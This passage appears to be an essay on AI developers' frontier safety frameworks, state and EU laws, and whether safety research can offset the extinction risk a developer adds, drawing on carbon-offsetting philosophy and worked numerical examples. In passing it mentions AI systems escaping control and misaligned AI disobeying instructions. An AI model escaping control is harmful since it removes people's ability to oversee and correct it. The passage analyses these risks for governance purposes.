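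Meta's framework of February 2025 has the most permissive wording. A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this is the but-for test that fails when two fires merge. If two companies each release a model that could guide a terrorist through making the same weapon, neither model uniquely enables the attack, so neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

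Microsoft and Amazon do not make their safeguards depend on rivals so openly. Both measure how much a model helps beyond what is already available. Amazon refers to public research and "existing tools, such as internet search", and those tools might include other companies' models.

### When lowering safeguards adds no risk

OpenAI's second condition requires that total risk stay roughly level. Williams and colleagues argue that a company would struggle to show this. It would have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, but companies find even their own models hard to assess. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without knowing whether the model needed them. A company would also have to show that the rival's protections are weaker, though the rival may keep some of them secret.

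Even with perfect information, misuse stays level only if people who want to cause harm know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Suppose 100 groups try to make a biological weapon. Each has a 1% chance of success alone and a 2% chance with an unprotected model. A rival has released such a model, but only 40 of the groups know about it and can use it. The table shows the expected number of successes before and after a better-known company drops its own safeguards.

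| Circumstances | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups can use the rival's model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Only 40 can | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Only 40 can, and using both models raises the chance to 2.5% | 1.4 | At least 2.2 |

In the second row, the company's decision raises the expected number of successful attacks by 43%, although the company has only copied a rival. The last figure assumes that the same 40 groups use both models and the other 60 use only the better-known one.

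Accidents differ from misuse because they can happen without anyone seeking out a dangerous model. A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice endangers whoever uses it, so a second unsafe chatbot with its own users endangers more people. The case for accepting a model because it is no more dangerous than existing ones is even weaker for loss of control, since each system may escape control separately.

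A company that copied a careless rival might also be liable for the resulting harm, much as people who start separate fires that merge can each be liable for the damage. Williams and colleagues add that a developer that had introduced a safeguard and later weakened it would have an especially weak defence, because it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

### What the laws measure

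Anthropic notes that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These frameworks draw on the companies' voluntary policies but don't have to match them. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI has also published a compliance framework.

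On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is designed to satisfy both California and EU requirements. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These harms are far smaller than extinction, and smaller than those in OpenAI's voluntary framework. "Materially contribute" is also a broader standard than Meta's, because a model can contribute to an attack that would have happened without it.

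SB 53 starts from the risk a model creates, so its measure is closest to added risk, with a pre-AI baseline for information. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI system that underlies chatbots. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that its model adds no such risk. The law sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, but developers must publish and follow thresholds they choose themselves.

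New York's law also works mainly through disclosure and risk management. It requires companies to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, which means examining the risk a model poses. This duty does not by itself set a maximum level of risk or require a company to subtract the risk its rivals pose. Whether a company uses absolute or marginal risk therefore depends largely on what it writes in its framework.

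The EU Code comes closer to an absolute-risk test, because a company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the framework it wrote for the Code, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as if it has. The framework's rule for accepting risk makes no exception for a rival with weaker safeguards, although OpenAI's voluntary framework does. The rule also doesn't offset a model's risks against other dangers the model might reduce, so it resembles the threshold form of the added-risk test, with OpenAI deciding what is acceptable. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI still measures the help a model gives relative to the tools available in 2021.

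Williams and colleagues found one place where the Code appears to permit comparison with other developers. A company may take open models into account when deciding how well to protect its own model from theft. This is reasonable because a thief gains little by stealing a model no more capable than one anyone can download. They found it less clear whether a company may also use its competitors as the baseline for safeguards against misuse or loss of control. The Code might therefore not allow a developer to rely on OpenAI's voluntary clause in Europe.

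## Offsetting imposed risk through safety work

A developer could admit that it adds to the risk of extinction but argue that its safety research, published standards and policy work remove at least as much. This defence differs from the argument that others would build anyway, because the developer accepts that its own work changes the risk. Philosophers have studied offsetting mostly through climate change, where air passengers pay to cancel the emissions from their flights.

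### Cancelling a harm or making up for it

In *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome (2012) separates the duty to make the world better from the duty not to harm other people. He cites a rough estimate that someone born in a rich country in 1950 will emit about 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a lifetime, which shortens other people's lives by some months in total. Offsetting a year's emissions costs a few hundred dollars and saves a day or two of life. A charity that treats tuberculosis could use the same money to give one person many more years of life. So people who only want to do good should keep emitting and give to the charity. Broome thinks they should offset anyway, because otherwise they are harming people. He argues that someone who adds a tonne of gas and removes a tonne leaves the climate unchanged and does no harm.

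By this reasoning, a developer that adds extinction risk cannot make up for it with new medicines, because they do good without cancelling the risk. But the reasoning also lets people avoid guilt for little money. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) points out that an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt for about $210, and rejects the view that implies this.

John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, compare an air passenger who buys carbon offsets to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in other people's homes. The donation prevents at least as many deaths as the fire caused, but the arson is still wrong. They argue that offsetting works the same way because the weather is chaotic. Emissions over the Atlantic in May and a new forest in the Congo Basin in June do not cancel out.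 Storms still form at different times and places, and some people die who would otherwise have lived.

Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, focus on the risks people face. In a later paper, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they use the example of a lottery in which the number on a ball decides who will suffer a harm. Shaking the bag before the draw will probably change who is harmed, but it makes nobody more likely to be harmed. They think emitting and offsetting can be like shaking the bag, provided the offsets are large enough and come at the right time.

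They also compare two people whose motor boats leak toxin into a river above a town. Meg runs a machine that removes as much toxin from the river as her boat adds, so nobody downstream is in more danger. Greg runs his machine in a different river. He protects the people downstream there but endangers the people in the town, who get no benefit from his machine.

John and colleagues think that judging acts only by each person's risk permits too much. In one of their cases, a mercenary fires into the air so that her bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws them her bulletproof vest. She doesn't know who will pick it up, so each person's chance of dying returns to what it was, yet she still seems to have acted wrongly. They add that anyone who accepts such offsets must either let people offset every wrong, including arson, or draw an implausibly sharp line between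 wrongs that are almost equally bad.

In *Axiology, Morality, Law*, Alexander thinks that people can offset carbon emissions but not a nuclear attack on a city. Building a dangerous AI system resembles both. As with emissions, the developer does not intend to kill anyone, and the danger is a by-product of something else it wants. But the system could kill far more people than a nuclear attack on one city.

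### Why extinction is a special case

Greg's problem mostly disappears when the danger is extinction, because anything that makes extinction less likely protects everyone the launch endangers. The comparison with arson is also weaker. Saving other families doesn't help the family in the burning house, but extinction leaves no survivors, so an offset cannot spare some people at the expense of others.

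Repair, however, is impossible, because an extinction leaves nobody to compensate. The only useful offset is one that prevents the harm.

Delay matters much less for carbon offsets than for AI safety work, because everyone could die during a year without protection from AI. Barry and Cullity start from an estimate that a lifetime of emissions takes six months of life from other people, and they assume that the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If the offsets take effect a year late on average, the remaining harm is about four hours of lost life. Mintz-Woo (2024) still argues, in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, that the delay can increase the risks.

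### What an offset has to achieve

Suppose rivals are building advanced AI and total extinction risk over the century is 10%. A new developer joins them and adds 2 percentage points. The rivals adopt its safety research, which removes 3 points, so the total falls to 9%. In a population of eight billion, the developer's AI work causes 160 million expected deaths and its safety research prevents 240 million. Whether the risk it removes offsets the risk it adds depends on five conditions.

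A developer can offset the risk it imposes only with risk reductions it did not already owe. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, discusses a case in which townspeople hire a boater to remove 100 units of toxin from their river. He removes them, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. The cleaning cannot excuse his boating, because he owed the townspeople that work once they had paid him for it. Likewise, a developer cannot offset its risk with research that a government paid for or safeguards that the law requires.

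Work that makes the developer's own system safer can't offset the risk that system adds, because the estimate of added risk already includes it. If the system would have added 5 points of risk without safeguards and adds 2 with them, the 3-point reduction has already been counted. A developer also gets no credit for results that other researchers would soon have published. A developer who justifies building a system on the grounds that someone else would build it can't consistently take full credit for research that someone else would also do.

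The reduction also has to be large enough, and merely matching the added risk may not suffice. In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster considers a rule under which the reason for the good act must be two or three times as strong as the reason against the bad one. If causing a danger is twice as bad as failing to remove one, adding 2 points of risk requires removing at least 4. Old risks may also need to be offset. In *Offsetting and Past Emissions*, Tank argues that people have to offset what they emitted years ago because it is still doing harm. A developer that released an open-weight model might likewise owe reductions for as long as people use the copies.

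The size of an offset is much harder to check for AI than for carbon, because safety research has no unit equivalent to a tonne of gas. Broome prefers offsetting to compensation partly because people can count tonnes more reliably than they can estimate harm.

Timing can reverse the result. If half of the rivals' danger comes before the research is ready, the research removes only 1.5 points and the total rises to 10.5%. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had warned against scaling at full speed for much longer, and *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established". If his warning is right, AI development is getting ahead of the research that would have to offset its risk.

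Timing also affects whether the offset reaches the same people. If the launch endangers everyone this year and the research protects people 30 years from now, an 80-year-old bears the risk and will probably never receive the protection.

Finally, the offset should not depend on the same assumptions as the estimate of the risk. Suppose both figures in the example depend on the developer's alignment methods. If the methods are sound, building AI adds no risk and the developer's research removes 4 points. If they are flawed, building AI adds 8 points and the research removes none. With a 75% chance that the methods are sound, the developer adds 2 points on average and removes 3, as in the example. But if the true chance is 50%, it adds 4 points and removes 2, so the expected one-point reduction becomes a two-point increase. Work on pandemic defences would be a more reliable offset, because it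 could still protect people if the alignment methods failed.

### Credit for making rivals safer

Even if the 3 points met all these conditions, Barry and Cullity would object to them, because the developer removes them by making other people less dangerous. They distinguish sequestering, which removes a danger, from forestalling, which stops someone else from adding one. Berkey explains that planting trees sequesters carbon, whereas giving people cleaner cooking stoves forestalls emissions they would otherwise have caused.

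In Barry and Cullity's boating version of forestalling, a man pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boating trip and then goes boating himself. The river is no dirtier than if he had done nothing. They still think he acts wrongly, and they compare the result with how the river would be if neither man went boating.

Safety research that rivals adopt is like the cleaner stoves. In the example, it prevents 3 of the 10 points of risk, so by this standard the right comparison is with 7%. The developer leaves the total at 9%, which is 2 points worse, and gets no credit for its research. Sequestering 2 points of risk instead would be difficult, because natural dangers are too small and most of the larger dangers, such as war and engineered pandemics, come from other people. Defences against AI models already in circulation might qualify.

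Berkey considers the rule too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater and Ned each plan a trip that would add 100. If the boater spends $100 to remove 100 units, 1,100 remain, because Ned still goes out. If he instead pays Ned $50 to stay at home and spends $50 to remove 50 units, 1,050 remain. Barry and Cullity's rule permits the first plan and forbids the second, although the second is better for the town. Berkey proposes that people spend at least as much as full sequestering would cost, on whatever combination of measures leaves the least risk.

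That proposal does not help a developer with nothing to sequester. Berkey agrees that if no machine can remove the toxin, paying Ned does not make the boat trip permissible, because the boater would be using Ned's bad intentions as an excuse for his own enjoyment. He allows that someone else's bad intentions can help justify an otherwise wrongful act if the justification rests on the interests of the people in danger, as when a bystander uses force to stop a murder. A developer could appeal to this exception if it built AI only to protect people from reckless rivals, but one that built it mainly for profit would be more like the boater.

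### Research without the building

The separation objection is that the developer could do the safety research without building the dangerous system. Foerster illustrates the general point with Jeff, who eats meat for a year and gives an extra $200 to animal charities, enough to prevent as much harm to animals as his diet causes. Jeff could give the money without eating meat. Foerster thinks such offsets are morally questionable largely because the person could do the good act without the bad one, and he counts a good act as an offset only if this is possible.

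The fair comparison for the developer is therefore with research alone. The table shows the options in the example, including cases where research is less effective without a frontier system.

| Choice | Points added | Points removed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither build nor do research | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Build without research | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| Build and do research | 2 | 3 | 9% |
| Research alone, equally effective | 0 | 3 | 7% |
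| Research alone, half as effective | 0 | 1.5 | 8.5% |
| Research alone, a quarter as effective | 0 | 0.75 | 9.25% |

If *a* is the risk that building adds, *k* the reduction from research with building and *s* the reduction from research alone, building and research together are better only if

k − a > s

Here *k* − *a* is 1 point, so building is worthwhile only if research alone would remove less than 1 point of risk. For that to be true, the research would have to lose more than two-thirds of its effect without building.

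Developers can reply that it would lose that much, because useful safety work needs frontier models, money and influence. Foerster also describes a case with this structure, in which a rescuer can reach five people in danger only by stepping on the foot of a man who is blocking the path. Foerster does not count this as offsetting, because the rescuer cannot do the good act without the harmful one. John and colleagues doubt that it is offsetting when the harm provides the means to do good, and suggest that it is a choice of the lesser evil. If the developer's reply succeeds, the developer can no longer call its safety work an offset, and has to show that total risk is lower with its project than with any alternative open to it.

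Researchers who need frontier models have a good reason to be given access to them, but they don't always have to build the models themselves. With the kind of access that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators, a research group might study a company's model without training its own. The group would still need the company's permission, and it might not be able to run the training experiments it wanted. Sales can pay for research on a scale that few charities could match, although governments could. Influence is probably harder to get from outside the industry than access or funding, because companies copy practices from competitors that are winning customers or staff.

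Anyone who gives this reply also has to justify the amount of building. Suppose a smaller project, well behind the frontier, would add 0.5 percentage points of risk and support research that removed 2. Total risk would fall from 10% to 8.5%, which is lower than with the full project, even though the smaller project's research would remove less risk.

### What Anthropic and its staff say

Amodei wants overall risk to be lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. In the example, that means comparing a 9% risk if Anthropic exists with a 10% risk if it does not. Anthropic could achieve this and still face the objection that its researchers might have reduced the risk to 7% without building anything.

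Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, addressed that objection when he left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he gives a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He still thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like. He lists good things a leading developer can do, including sharing alignment research, showing the public how models misbehave, supporting regulation and "freaking out at the right time and in the right way". He is wary of counting on Anthropic to do such things when they would seriously hurt its business.

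Carlsmith feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he warns that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that it may mislead because the company has attracted so many safety researchers. This is the separation objection applied to a whole company. He does not estimate how much those researchers would achieve elsewhere, so his comparison does not determine the size of *s*.

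Carlsmith doesn't claim that safety work cancels the risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway. He also thinks that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He supports efforts to stop everyone from building it until people know much more about safety, and thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. After joining the company, he wrote another essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, in which he speaks only for himself.

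Carlsmith also judges his own choice separately from Anthropic's. Even if the company did more harm than good, he thinks it could be right for some people to do safety work there. A safety researcher adds less to the danger than the company does, but may still help the company grow. He acknowledges an argument that his own project may remove little risk, since most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from systems that disobey their instructions, however good those are.

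One reader objected to Carlsmith accepting shares in Anthropic, arguing that someone who assesses an AI's safety should not stand to lose a fortune if the assessment is unfavorable. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly so that he could give money away, and to keep reconsidering the decision.

### Whether safety work spreads

The 3 points in the example depend on rivals adopting the developer's work. Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice that spread after Anthropic introduced it, although references to competitors' models also spread through the frameworks. The order of events does not prove that other developers copied Anthropic, and publishing a framework does not by itself make any system safer.

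Information can spread faster, as when Anthropic responded to OpenAI's perplexity figures with its own within two weeks. But figures that help companies agree on safety limits also reveal each company's progress to its competitors.

Remmelt (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that this kind of double effect is normal inside AI companies, because methods for inspecting and aligning a model also help engineers turn it into a product, and research on dangerous abilities can give others the idea of building them. Carlsmith thinks parts of the safety community have worried too much about speeding up AI in this way, but sees arguments on both sides. Neither Remmelt nor Carlsmith measures the effect.

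Rivals could also respond to better safety methods by taking more risks. Suppose the danger from an AI system depends on the ratio of its capability to the safety work behind it. A rival that receives enough research to double its safety work can then double its system's capability without changing the danger. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a model in which a laboratory cancels the whole benefit of extra safety work in this way if its staff consider life without AI as bad as a catastrophe caused by AI. In the example, the developer would merely break even if rivals used up just a third of the benefit by building more capable systems, because the research would then remove 2 points instead of 3.
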